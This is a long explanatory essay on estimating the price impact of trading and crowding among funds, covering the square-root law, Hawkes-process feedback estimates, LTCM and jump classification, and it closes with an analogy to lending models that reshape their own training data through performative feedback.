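Comparing days when the fund bought a lot with days when it bought little will overstate the effect of its buying on prices if the fund has any skill at forecasting. Suppose it buys on days when good news is coming, and prices rise by 1% on those days, 0.8 percentage points because of the news and 0.2 because of the buying. The comparison would attribute the whole 1% to the buying.

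Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, tried to correct this bias with a model trained on artificial markets in which hidden information drives both trading and prices. They tested it in a market simulator, where researchers can rerun the same session without a given order. The model estimated an average impact of 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 measured from the reruns. Real markets can't be rerun, so for those they could report only that the model's estimates were consistent with price impact.

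Recorded prices don't solve the problem either, because they can't react to an imaginary order that a fund adds to the data. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (2026) notes that replayed market data passes a test of realism perfectly but shows no price response to added orders. Most funds therefore start from a rule for estimating price impact that researchers have fitted to millions of past orders.

### The square-root rule

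Funds usually split a large order into many small pieces and trade them over minutes, hours or days. On average, the whole order moves the price by about

impact = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume),

where Y is a constant not far from 1. With Y = 1 and daily volatility of 2%, a fund that buys 1% of the day's volume should expect to raise the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. An order four times as large should raise it by only 0.4%.

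The formula doesn't include the time the order takes. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, a slow order that makes up 0.1% of trading while it lasts has about the same impact as an order of equal size that makes up 1% and takes a tenth of the time. A simple model in which the effect of each piece of the order fades at a fixed rate predicts that the faster order will move the price about 3.2 times as far, a gap they think would be impossible to miss in the data. The rule describes averages over ordinary orders, so it may not apply to one as rushed as the E-mini sale of May 2010.

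The best test of how widely the rule holds is Sato and Kanazawa's (2024) *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated a trader's successive market orders in the same direction as pieces of one large order, and estimated the exponent separately for each stock. An exponent of 0.5 means that impact grows with the square root of order size, while 1 would mean that doubling an order doubles its impact. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated markets with an exponent of exactly 0.5 and the same amount of data gave the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the variation between stocks could be chance. The average across 1,293 active traders was 0.493, so the rule doesn't seem to depend much on who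 is trading either.

The exponent is better established than the multiplier, Y. Sato and Kanazawa's average for Y was 0.84 across stocks but 1.50 across traders. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) reconstructed large orders in Apple shares from 178 days of anonymous trading data. A square root fitted the data clearly better than a straight line, but Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. The fund in the example would estimate its own impact at between 0.07% and 0.30%, depending on which of these values it used.

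Researchers also disagree somewhat about the shape. *Beyond the square root* (2014) reports that a logarithm fits the data better, though the two curves can be hard to tell apart over the middle of the range. In US data the square root works well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Smaller orders have an impact closer to proportional to their size, and the curve flattens for larger ones.

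Researchers also disagree about why the rule holds, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) acknowledges. Bonart proposes that other traders learn the habits of each regular participant and adjust prices to match. Bouchaud and colleagues doubt that anyone could sort anonymous trades by sender well enough to do this. On one reading, the proposal also implies that an order placed long after a fund's last one should break the rule. That doesn't seem to fit the data at their own firm, the hedge fund Capital Fund Management (CFM), though they intend to check again. They favour a mechanical explanation, in which the price has to move until enough people are willing to trade the required volume. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) also argues for a mechanical origin, using data from Tokyo. If this is right, a forced sale that carries no information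 can move prices as far as a well-informed one.

### How the impact fades

Once an order is complete, its impact starts to shrink. In *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019) followed prices after about 8 million institutional orders in US shares. On average, about two-thirds of the peak impact remained at the end of the same day. The decline continued the next day, and after several weeks about a third was left. For the fund in the example, a peak impact of 0.2% would fall to 0.13% by the close and perhaps 0.07% after 50 trading days.

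The last figure is very uncertain. With daily volatility of 2%, a typical price move over 50 days is 2% × √50 = 14%, about 200 times the effect the researchers were looking for. One plausible curve they fitted levelled off at about 40% of the impact at the first close, and another levelled off at zero, give or take 19%. An earlier paper with the same title, *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (2014), removed the price moves that the investor had correctly predicted and found that the remaining impact faded to zero or nearly zero. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found the same pattern of decay in orders reconstructed from public records.

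Later orders can hide the decay. In the US data, institutional investors' orders tended to go in the same direction for weeks, so new purchases held the price up as the effect of earlier ones faded. The researchers had to remove the effect of these later orders to isolate the effect of a single order. A fund that doesn't make this correction may see very little reversal after it finishes buying and conclude that the price change is permanent.

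### When ten funds make the same trade

Suppose nine other funds follow the same signal, and each also buys 1% of the day's volume. Together the ten buy 10%, and the price rises by 2% × √0.10 = 0.63%. A fund that knows only about its own order subtracts 0.2% for its own impact and is left with 0.43 percentage points, which it will probably attribute to news or a change in the market.

| Funds buying 1% of volume each | Rise in price | Each fund's estimate of its own impact | Rise left unexplained | Reduction in the rise if one fund stays out |
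|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% | none | 0.20 points |
| 4 | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.20 points | 0.05 points |
| 10 | 0.63% | 0.20% | 0.43 points | 0.03 points |

The last column shows that the fund, which underestimated the other funds' effect on the price, also overestimated its own. Without its order, the other nine would still have raised the price by 0.60%, so its order added only 0.03 percentage points. If all ten funds make the same mistake and estimate their own effect at 0.2%, their estimates add up to 2%, more than three times the actual rise.

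The calculation assumes that the price responds to the total of all orders. It could instead respond to each order separately, in which case the ten impacts would add up to 2%. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 7.7 million institutional orders in US shares from January 2007 to June 2010, averaging about five orders per stock per day. The researchers fitted a formula that allowed for either possibility or anything in between, and the best fit was very close to the square root of net buying. This makes sense in an anonymous market, where nobody can tell ten small buyers from one large one. If six of the ten funds bought and four sold, the price would rise by only 0.28%.

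This is good evidence about averages, but the formula explained only about a third of 1% of the variation in daily price changes. A manager can't use it to work out how much of a given day's fall came from other funds. The data also covered only about 5% of market volume, and some investors' orders appeared as several separate ones.

Even a weak tendency to trade together can matter. Among orders that probably came from different managers, the correlation between directions was only about 0.025, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always trade the same way. Two managers who compared their trades would hardly notice it. In one version of the researchers' model, with N such orders, each acts as if it were 1 + 0.025 × (N − 1) times as large, so with 41 orders, each acts as if it were twice as large.

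Bucci and colleagues also found a sign of crowding that a fund can look for in its own records. Even the smallest orders tended to coincide with a price move in the same direction. Orders that small can't have moved the price, so the researchers interpret the move as the effect of other investors' correlated orders. In the ten-fund example, a fund that cut its order almost to zero would still see the price rise by about 0.60% on the days it bought. But a fund with good forecasts would see a similar pattern without a crowd, because it would buy just before good news. The test separates a fund's own impact from other causes, but it doesn't distinguish other funds' trades from real changes in value.

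If a fund's trades are unrelated to everyone else's, the others' impacts cancel out on average over many days, and the plain square-root rule holds. A fund can therefore use the rule safely until its strategy becomes popular, but it can't tell from the formula when that happens. *Trading with the Crowd* proves an extreme version of this problem for its own model, in which each trader's influence on the joint price distortion approaches zero as the number of traders grows. A fund in a large crowd is then almost right to assume that its own trades don't affect the price, even though the crowd's trades together do.

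### Finding a crowd in the order flow

Every purchase is also a sale, so it isn't obvious what makes one side of a trade crowded. According to *Radical Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2021), a side is crowded when its investors are more likely to act together than those on the other side. If they do act together, and outsiders can guess the signal they trade on, their trading should be detectable in the market's records.

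Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues (2020), in *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding*, looked for such a trace in about 1,600 US stocks between 2011 and 2018. They worked out which stocks a fund following a well-known factor, such as momentum, would want to hold each day. Because trading is expensive, they assumed that the fund would move towards these holdings gradually, over several months. The daily changes in this slower portfolio gave them a list of expected purchases and sales. Like Khandani and Lo's test strategy for August 2007, the list stands in for portfolios that outsiders can't see.

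They then compared the expected orders with the actual imbalance in each stock,

imbalance = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells),

counting a trade as a buy if the buyer paid more than the midpoint between the best bid and offer. With 600 buys and 400 sells, the imbalance is 0.2.

Momentum gave the clearest result, with a correlation of just over 0.01 in size, which is tiny but much larger than in shuffled data. Trades tended to go against momentum, the opposite of the expected direction. However, orders waiting in the market went the expected way, as did a separate set of institutional orders whose direction was recorded directly. Volpati and colleagues conclude that momentum funds mostly post offers and wait for someone else to accept them, which makes the other side appear to have initiated the trade. Someone who saw only the completed trades might have concluded that investors were abandoning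 momentum.

The market-wide results were similar but weaker for value, which buys cheap stocks, and weaker still for size, which buys small companies and shorts large ones. Funds following these two factors change their holdings slowly, so their trading is harder to detect in daily data. In the institutional orders, the correlations for both were barely significant and had the opposite sign. Momentum crowding rose from 2012 in the market-wide data, but the yearly estimates for value and size were too noisy to show a trend. Because this method is poor at detecting slow strategies, the weak results for value don't mean that few funds follow it.

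Volpati and colleagues also estimated how much momentum traders were collectively costing themselves. By their rough calculation, trading costs had grown to about the size of the strategy's profits, so the textbook version barely broke even. The calculation assumes that impact is proportional to order size, which they admit is hard to reconcile with the square-root rule. They add that other versions of the strategy were less crowded and still profitable. Most of the researchers worked at CFM, which has an interest in that conclusion.

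A fund can apply the same method to its own secret signal. It subtracts its own trades from the market's imbalance and checks whether the remainder is still in the same direction as its planned orders. If so, other investors are probably reacting to similar information. Outsiders can't do this for a signal they don't know, which limits the method's use for finding crowds of AI traders whose models generate their own signals. Self-excitation models use the timing of trades instead, so they don't require guessing the signal.

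Order-flow measures detect everyday crowding, but the larger danger is that investors exit a strategy together. Bouchaud roughly estimates that if investors withdrew $250 billion from value strategies over a year, typical market-neutral value portfolios would lose about 20% from price impact alone. If the loss grows with the square root of the amount withdrawn, withdrawing a quarter as much ($62.5 billion) would still cause a loss of about 10%. Both figures extrapolate the square-root rule far beyond most of the evidence for it, which comes from orders completed within a day.

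Bouchaud was writing after two bad years for value investing. He thought the estimate matched the industry's recent losses, but admitted that there was "no smoking gun". He pointed out that the valuation gap between cheap and expensive stocks had widened since 2016. If too many investors had been competing to buy cheap stocks, the gap should have narrowed, whereas sales by investors abandoning the strategy would widen it. A real improvement in the prospects of the expensive companies would also widen it. A manager who had lost 20% and saw no sign of a crash could easily conclude that buying cheap stocks no longer worked, and sell along with everyone else.

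### Randomised trading tests

A fund can estimate its effect on prices by leaving some of its trading decisions to chance. Each morning it could toss a coin and place its order only on heads. Good news is equally likely on heads and tails, so the difference in average price moves between the two kinds of day estimates the order's impact without the bias of comparisons drawn from old data. The fund could also randomise when it starts trading, or whether it places half or all of the order.

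Prices also move for many other reasons, which makes the effect hard to measure. With 2% daily volatility, the standard error of the estimated difference after n coin tosses is 4% / √n. Reducing this to 0.1%, half the impact of a lone fund, takes 1,600 tosses, or over six years of daily trading in one stock. Testing in hundreds of stocks would be quicker, but the fund gives up whatever it would have earned on days when the coin lands tails.

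A cheaper option is to place every order and randomise only how to execute it, as in an A/B test. The hedge fund AHL did this in 2016 in ten stock index futures markets, randomly assigning orders within a certain range of sizes to a human trader or an algorithm. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) analysed almost 2,300 of these orders. For confidentiality, AHL called the two methods A and B without revealing which was the human.

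The outcome was slippage, roughly how much worse the average price of the completed order was than the market's midpoint price. Method B cost about 1.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more, or around $2,200 on a $20 million order. To check whether this was luck, Bojinov and Shephard supposed that the choice of method made no difference, so each order would have had the same slippage under either method. They then simulated the random assignment many times, and a gap this large appeared about 1% of the time. Most of the evidence came from two of the ten markets, and in the other eight the difference could easily have been chance.

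Method A typically took about three times as long to complete an order. This can be consistent with the square-root rule, in which time doesn't matter, because slippage also includes the cost of accepting other people's prices, and a faster method may accept them more often.

Because impact fades slowly, one order can affect the cost of the next. With three orders and two methods there are eight possible sequences, and the fund observes only one of them. Bojinov and Shephard therefore took the earlier choices as given and estimated the effect of the latest one. They also tested whether the method used for one order affected the slippage of later orders, and found little evidence that it did.

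Now suppose the fund that tosses the coin belongs to the crowd of ten. On heads, all ten funds buy and the price rises by 0.63%. On tails, only the other nine buy and it rises by 0.60%. The test correctly shows that the fund's own order adds about 0.03 percentage points. But the other nine buy on both kinds of day, so the comparison doesn't measure their effect. The fund could reasonably conclude that its trading hardly matters and that the market tends to rise when its signal is positive, although the funds' shared strategy is causing the entire rise. Even the fund's own effect would be hard to detect, since it would take about 60,000 tosses to reduce the standard error to half that size.

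More data of the same kind won't help, because the other funds act on the shared signal however the coin lands. The test does measure the effect of trades that the fund's own order provokes, such as a momentum trader buying because the fund has pushed the price up, since those happen only on heads. In an A/B test of execution, the fund places its order either way, so the comparison doesn't even measure the full impact of its own trading.

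To measure their combined effect on the price, all ten funds would have to hold back from trading on the same randomly chosen days. The difference between those days and the others would then be 0.63%. Competing funds are unlikely to agree to this, and each would first have to identify the other nine.

### Long-Term Capital Management and comparison by overlap

Another approach is to compare positions that many funds hold with similar ones that few hold. Suppose a fund has two bond trades that react equally to news. In a panic, the popular one loses 8% and the one that nobody else holds loses 3%. The 5-point difference is an estimate of how much the crowd's selling added to the loss. This method doesn't require anyone to stop trading, but the two trades have to be alike in other ways. In November 2026, for example, Taiwan's ties to Nvidia made it a poor comparison for Korea.

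The near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 is a good case for this kind of comparison. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* describes one of the simplest trades used by the group that founded the fund. The newest US government bond usually costs slightly more than nearly identical older ones because it is easier to sell. A trader could short the new bond, buy an older one and wait for the difference to disappear as the new bond aged. For 30-year bonds, the difference in yield was seldom much more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the trade was worth doing only with a lot of borrowed money. In August 1997 LTCM had $126 billion of assets and $6.7 billion of capital. A 1% fall in the value of those assets, with no offsetting gain elsewhere, would have cost it 19% of its capital.

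Many of these trades had a known end point, when the bonds matured. MacKenzie explains that if LTCM could hold such a trade until then, it had to make a profit, whatever prices did in between. A wider gap between two safe bonds in 1998 therefore didn't mean that either would pay out less, as it could have with shares. The gap could still have reflected a real change, though, if investors had good reasons to start paying more for bonds that are easy to sell.

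LTCM had earned investors over 40% a year after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and its success attracted the copycat funds and bank trading desks that Danielsson and Shin describe. Salomon, a bank where many of LTCM's partners had worked, held similar trades and began closing some of them in July 1998. After Russia's default in August, investors who had lost money there sold other holdings to raise cash. LTCM had mostly avoided risky emerging markets, as the London Review of Books' *Fear in the Markets* notes, but it held many of the assets these investors were selling.

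*How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* (Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998) describes the morning of Friday 21 August, when LTCM's staff logged on to find that US government bonds were soaring and their usual relationship to other securities had broken down. LTCM lost $550 million that day, and nearly half the partners were out of the office. An article by the journalist Michael Lewis, reproduced in Value Investing World's *Michael Lewis' 1999 Article on LTCM* (2011), gives the total loss as more than $4 billion in six weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then coordinated a group of large banks that put in new capital.

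Losses on so many trades at once have two main explanations. Frightened investors everywhere may have wanted the safest and most easily sold assets, which LTCM had shorted. Or LTCM's imitators may have been closing the same trades and pushing prices against it. A rush to safety should have hurt LTCM's popular and unpopular trades alike, if they were equally risky, while imitators closing their trades should mainly have hurt the trades they had copied. LTCM's partners later remarked that the few positions other traders didn't know about recovered quickly, and that the well-known ones had caused the trouble. This is what we would expect if the imitators' trades were an important cause of the losses.

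It is still only a remark, and the people who made it had an obvious reason to favor this explanation over the possibility that they had misjudged the risks. LTCM had few unknown positions and hadn't chosen at random which trades to keep quiet. The unknown positions may have been smaller or easier to sell, and so quicker to recover whether or not other traders knew about them. A proper test would list the positions that were crowded before the crisis and match each with an uncrowded one of similar size, risk and trading volume.

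A position can also be well known without being widely held. Traders who knew LTCM's positions could have traded ahead of it in 1998, as others had sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987. If they did, some of LTCM's losses came from others knowing its trades, and choosing trades that nobody else held would not have been enough to protect it.

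## Statistical tests for market activity that feeds on itself

Comparing crowded positions with uncrowded ones requires knowing who held what. Other methods use only the timing of price changes to try to measure feedback, so anyone with market data can apply them. If price changes come in bursts, one change may be triggering the next.

### The Hawkes process

A Hawkes process is a statistical model of events that make further events more likely, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a market, the events are usually changes in the mid-price, the midpoint between the best bid and ask. Some events arrive from outside at a rate μ, for example because of news. Each event then raises the chance of more events for a while. The rate at time t is

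rate(t) = μ + the sum of h(t − tᵢ) over all earlier events,

where tᵢ is the time of an earlier event and h is the extra rate it still adds after that delay. Adding up h over all delays gives the branching ratio, n, which is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly.

Those events trigger others in turn. With n = 0.7, one outside event leads on average to 0.7 events directly, then 0.7² = 0.49 in the next generation, and so on. Counting the first event, the total is

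1 + n + n² + … = 1 / (1 − n) = 3.3.

At n = 0.7, an outside rate of 1 event a second produces about 3.3 events a second, 70% of which are reactions to earlier events. The multiplier is 1/(1 − n), as in the single-fund illustration. The total rises to 10 events a second at n = 0.9 and 100 at n = 0.99, and when n is above 1 the activity can grow without limit.

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data averaging 2 events a second. Events arrive almost as evenly as if they were independent when n = 0.3, but when n = 0.9, long empty stretches separate bursts that reach 20–30 events a second.

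### Rising feedback or faster reactions?

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to 24 million mid-price changes in E-mini futures from 1998 to 2010. They used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed a constant outside rate within each one. Their estimate of n was around 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002, and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They concluded that feedback caused more than 70% of recent price changes, and linked the increase to algorithmic trading. When they randomized the times of each day's price changes within that day, the high estimates disappeared, so n wasn't simply rising with the amount of activity.

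During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, n reached 0.95, compared with an average of 0.72 beforehand. On 27 April 2010, after Standard & Poor's cut Greece's credit rating, prices also fell sharply in heavy trading, but n stayed within its normal range. We would expect this if news caused the April fall and feedback caused much of the May one.

Filimonov and Sornette also found that n was already unusually high at about 2:30 pm on 6 May, and suggested using it as an early warning. Two events are too few to show how often such a warning would be false. They called a reading abnormal if it was above the 95th percentile, which happens in one window out of twenty. With a new window every five minutes, that means about four abnormal readings on an average day.

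*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) studied the same futures and found n close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. The main difference was the choice of h. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that an event's influence fades exponentially, and their short windows missed any influence lasting more than half an hour. Hardiman and colleagues let the influence fade much more slowly, so a price change could still matter days later, and fitted two months of data at a time.

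They then simulated a market in which n was always 1 but traders reacted faster each year. Filimonov and Sornette's method gave estimates of n for this market that were below 1 and rising, much like the published ones. On this account, the real market had always been highly reflexive and had only sped up.

An n of exactly 1 would be odd, because the average rate would then be finite only if the outside rate were zero. For financial markets, Hardiman and colleagues prefer to think of n as very slightly below 1, with news causing only a tiny share of price changes.

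### When the outside rate changes

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that a changing outside rate can produce the same result with no feedback at all. A simple way to see this is to estimate n from counts of events. In a Hawkes process with a constant outside rate, counts over long windows satisfy

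variance / mean = 1 / (1 − n)², so n = 1 − √(mean / variance).

Independent events at a constant rate have a variance equal to their mean, which correctly gives n = 0. Now suppose that events are still independent, but arrive at 0.8 a second on half of all days and 1.2 a second on the others. An analyst who combines the days and assumes a single outside rate gets these results:

| Length of window | Average count on quiet and busy days | Variance across all windows | Estimated n (true value 0) |
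|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 80 and 120 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 seconds | 800 and 1,200 | 41,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 seconds | 8,000 and 12,000 | 4,010,000 | 0.95 |

Longer windows increase the error because the random variation within each kind of day averages out, while the difference between the kinds of day remains. But real feedback with a long memory would also raise n in longer windows, since more of the delayed reactions fall inside them. The pattern in the table is therefore consistent with both sides of the dispute.

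According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Hardiman and Bouchaud later used a count-based estimate of this kind and again found a value near 1. The estimate doesn't require choosing a shape for h, but it still depends on the outside rate being constant. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) applies the same estimate to bankruptcies and repeats it after filtering out economic cycles, which may have outside causes. The filter also removes any feedback that acts over periods as long as those cycles.

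Filimonov and Sornette found similar errors when they fitted the full model. They joined two simulated stretches of data, each with a true n of 0.5. When the outside rates differed by 40%, the estimate was 0.9, and at 60% it was 1. They also simulated independent events using the actual number of E-mini price changes on each day, which often varied two- to fivefold within two months. The true n was 0, but the estimates were near 1 for most of the 14 years. A standard check of the model's fit didn't reveal the problem.

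Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual daily pattern of busier trading near the open and close, but this doesn't account for unusual days. On 18 September 2007, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by more than investors expected, and trading jumped at once. A correction based on the average day leaves most of that jump to be counted as feedback, even though it had an obvious outside cause.

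Recording errors can have a similar effect. Exchanges sent many price changes in packets, so the order of events within a packet was known better than their timing. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events, about seven a second, bundled them into one-second packets and spread each packet's events over a single millisecond. Their estimate of n was about 0.86.

Each side had shown that the other's method could produce the same result even if the other's conclusion was false, but neither simulation could show which kind of data the real market produces. Filimonov and Sornette's shorter windows avoid mixing quiet and busy days, but the outside rate can also change within a window. When they extended the windows to an hour in their 2012 paper, the model failed their statistical test in more than half of cases.

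Their flash crash result is particularly vulnerable to this problem because activity rose so suddenly, peaking at 194 mid-price changes in one second. The April comparison is somewhat reassuring, since trading volume rose almost as much that day without raising n, but the rate of price changes jumped much more sharply in May.

### Re-estimates with a changing outside rate

An obvious remedy is to let the outside rate vary, as *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) does for Japanese stock index futures. The researcher then has to decide how quickly it may vary. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, tested how much this decision matters for eight US stocks. These are the results for Intel in May 2017:

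| How often the outside rate may change | Estimated n | Further price changes triggered within one second |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 0.18 | 0.100 |
| Every 10 minutes | 0.27 | 0.102 |
| Every 30 minutes | 0.44 | 0.103 |
| Every hour | 0.51 | 0.103 |
| Once a day | 0.74 | 0.103 |

Each outside event leads to a total of 1.2 price changes under the first assumption and 3.8 under the last. The data don't clearly support either. Across the eight stocks in two months, 30-minute periods always scored better than daily ones on one standard criterion for choosing between models, but daily periods scored better on another in 14 of 16 cases. Lee concludes that the total branching ratio can't show whether markets are close to n = 1.

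The last column is much more stable, because the outside rate can't easily produce patterns that look like reactions within a second. The data still needed careful cleaning, since quotes from different exchanges reach the central US feed at slightly different times, and one price move often appears as two changes less than a millisecond apart. Without Lee's corrections, the estimates of feedback within one second were about three times as high.

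More data may not resolve the dispute about the total. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (2026) proves that, for processes with long memory and n close to 1, a long enough record can reveal the outside rate but not how far n is from 1. That distance matters because moving n from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles total activity. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) finds that estimates of n improve more slowly as data accumulate when memory is longer.

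Short bursts have the same ambiguity. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) notes that a temporary rise in either n or the outside rate can produce a burst, and that the total rate alone can't show which one rose. To compare the two explanations fairly, it gives both the same number of parameters and the same time resolution.

Researchers still treat n as the share of activity that comes from inside the market. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates n at 0.75 for bitcoin and concludes that the market itself determines about 75% of mid-price changes. Lee's results suggest that such a percentage means little unless the reader knows the model's assumptions about the outside rate.

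Calling all of this activity feedback is also misleading. Suppose a fund reads some news and buys shares in ten pieces over an hour, and each piece moves the price. If the model attributes the last nine moves to the first, it counts nine of the ten events as triggered, which corresponds to n = 0.9. But the fund decided on all ten purchases at the start, and nobody reacted to anybody else. Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge in their 2012 paper that the model covers order splitting as well as herding, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

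### Sorting price jumps by their shape

The Hawkes model also predicts how market activity should change around a single large price move. After surprise news, activity should rise suddenly from its normal level and then fade. Before a self-generated jump, activity should build gradually as small price moves set off others, and afterwards it should fade more slowly than it does after news. Researchers had already found both patterns in YouTube views and Amazon book sales.

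In *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021) studied price jumps in 300 New York Stock Exchange shares from 2015 to 2019. They defined a jump as a one-minute move of more than about four standard deviations, and matched jumps with Bloomberg articles that named the company. After grouping jumps that came close together and removing market-wide events, they had 106,680 groups. Only 1,073 of these, or 1%, began between one minute before and four minutes after such an article.

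Average volatility began to rise up to 75 minutes before jumps without news, but hardly rose before jumps linked to news. It also faded faster after the news jumps. A Hawkes model with n near 1 can match both speeds of decline with a change to a single parameter. But it also predicts that volatility should build up and decline symmetrically around a self-generated jump, and the measured build-up was weaker than the decline. Marcaccioli and colleagues suggest that some of the jumps they counted as self-generated may have followed news missing from their database.

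The method is less reliable for individual jumps. Given a random jump near news and another without news, it rates the first as more news-like about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At roughly that accuracy, a cut-off that catches two-thirds of the news jumps also flags about a third of the others. Only 321 of the 5,782 jumps in this test were near news, so about nine out of ten flagged jumps would have no matching article.

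*Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 37,452 jumps in 301 US stocks between 2015 and 2022, using a method trained without news. It describes the hour before and the hour after each jump with wavelets, short wave-shaped functions that measure how a series changes over different lengths of time, and then identifies the features that vary most. The most important was whether activity was stronger before or after the jump.

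Only about 4.3% of the jumps happened within three minutes of recorded news, yet about half had the shape expected after news, with more activity after the jump than before it. One reason Aubrun and colleagues give for this mismatch is that their sample included jumps shared by a whole industry, which the 2021 study had left out. Some of these probably had causes that no article about the company would mention. On 24 September 2019, for instance, 248 stocks jumped in the same minute when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump.

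The other reason is contagion. When several stocks jumped in the same minute, the group often included one with a gradual build-up, while most of the others jumped suddenly. Aubrun and colleagues suggest that traders in the other stocks reacted to the first stock's jump as news. In that case, a stock's jump can look externally caused even though it started inside the market. The published version, *Identifying new classes of financial price jumps with wavelets* (2025), keeps the conclusion that many joint jumps come from contagion. With one-minute data, though, the researchers couldn't see which stock moved first within the minute. The stock with the gradual build-up could also have been misclassified.

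They also found an unexpected third shape, with more activity before the jump than after it. These jumps may have been self-generated and quickly dismissed by traders, or traders may have been waiting for a scheduled announcement that turned out to be unimportant. Activity can also build up gradually before important news if the announcement is scheduled or leaks early.

The results also depend on which price moves researchers count. In *Fact or friction*, Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2026) used data on individual orders and found that many apparent jumps in less detailed data were bursts of volatility made up of many smaller moves. Both jump studies also leave out overnight moves, even though companies publish most of their major news overnight. In *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026), which uses a language model to match jumps in the whole market with news, only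 about 30% of jumps occurred during the trading day. The 1% and 4.3% figures are therefore weak evidence of how often news moves prices overall.

A more basic objection is that news can be private. If an investor learns something important and buys for an hour before others find out, the price record will show a gradual build-up, just as it would for a self-generated jump. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) replies that researchers should then study conditions inside the market, such as leverage and crowded positions, because these determine how far a small disturbance grows. This is a good reason to study fragile markets, but it doesn't help a fund decide whether a price change will last.

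Reversals might do more to distinguish jumps caused by trading itself from jumps caused by news. In the wavelet study, prices tended to turn back in the minute after a jump, except after the most news-like jumps. We would expect this if trading had temporarily pushed prices too far. But the difference holds only on average, and traders can overreact to real news too. Bouchaud, who worked on both jump studies, writes in *Why do prices jump?* that "we still aren't sure" after years of investigation.

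### Whose trades were responsible

Applied in the same way to one market over time, these methods can show whether price changes have become more clustered, how quickly they follow one another, and whether a jump came suddenly or after a build-up. They do not identify the traders, because fifty trades by one fund and one trade each by fifty funds could produce price changes at the same times, and the estimate of n would then be the same.

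A high n isn't even good evidence of crowding. Suppose ten funds receive the same signal but take different amounts of time to act on it. The first purchase predicts the other nine, so the model may treat it as their cause, although none of the funds is watching the others. If all ten instead trade at the same moment each afternoon, a model with a flexible outside rate may treat their trades as an outside event. The funds' combined trading is the same size in both cases, but it raises n only in the first.

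The model also doesn't measure how far prices moved. In Filimonov and Sornette's version, a small rise counts the same as a large fall, so two market makers adjusting their quotes up and down could produce a high n with no net change in price. An n of 0.95 during the flash crash therefore doesn't mean that feedback caused 95% of the fall.

A fund could learn a little more by marking its own trades in the data and estimating how many price changes follow each one. It would have to randomise the timing of its trades, for the same reason as when it measures price impact. The other funds' trades would still be anonymous. With account records like those the CFTC gave Kirilenko and colleagues, researchers could estimate separately how often one group's trades follow another's. They would still need to rule out that both groups were responding to the same news.

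## What the market episodes teach about AI systems that change their own data

Other users of predictive models, like funds, have to work out whose actions changed their data. Suppose a group of people each borrow from the same four lenders, and 6% of them would default in a given year if all four charged their standard interest rates. One lender starts to set its rates with a model that predicts defaults, charging more when the model predicts more of them. Higher rates make loans harder to repay, so each percentage point of predicted default adds 0.1 points to the group's actual default rate. The lender retrains the model every year on the latest defaults, and the prediction settles at 6 / (1 − 0.1) = 6.7%.

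Then the other three lenders buy the same model. Each adds another 0.1, and the prediction settles at 6 / (1 − 0.4) = 10%. The first lender's defaults rise by half, although it has not changed its methods. Its monitoring software detects drift, meaning that new data no longer resemble the data the model was trained on, and the lender will probably blame the economy.

Most parts of this example have a counterpart in the market episodes.

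| In a market | In the lending example |
|---|---|
| A fund's share of trading | The share of the group's loans that the model prices |
| Overlap between strategies | A shared supplier, base model or set of training data |
| Price impact | The extra defaults that higher rates cause |
| Leverage | How far the interest rate rises for each point of predicted default |
| A margin call | An alarm that triggers automatic retraining, a return to an older model (rollback) or a stop on lending |

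The leverage row is the loosest match. Leverage magnifies a fund's own losses, whereas steep pricing magnifies the effect on borrowers. But both determine how large an action follows from a given signal, so deployment share alone is a poor guide to influence. A model that prices every loan but barely changes the rates may have less influence than one that prices a quarter of the loans and doubles their rates.

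### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the general theory of such loops in 2020. A firm deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the best model to those data and deploys that one. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model.

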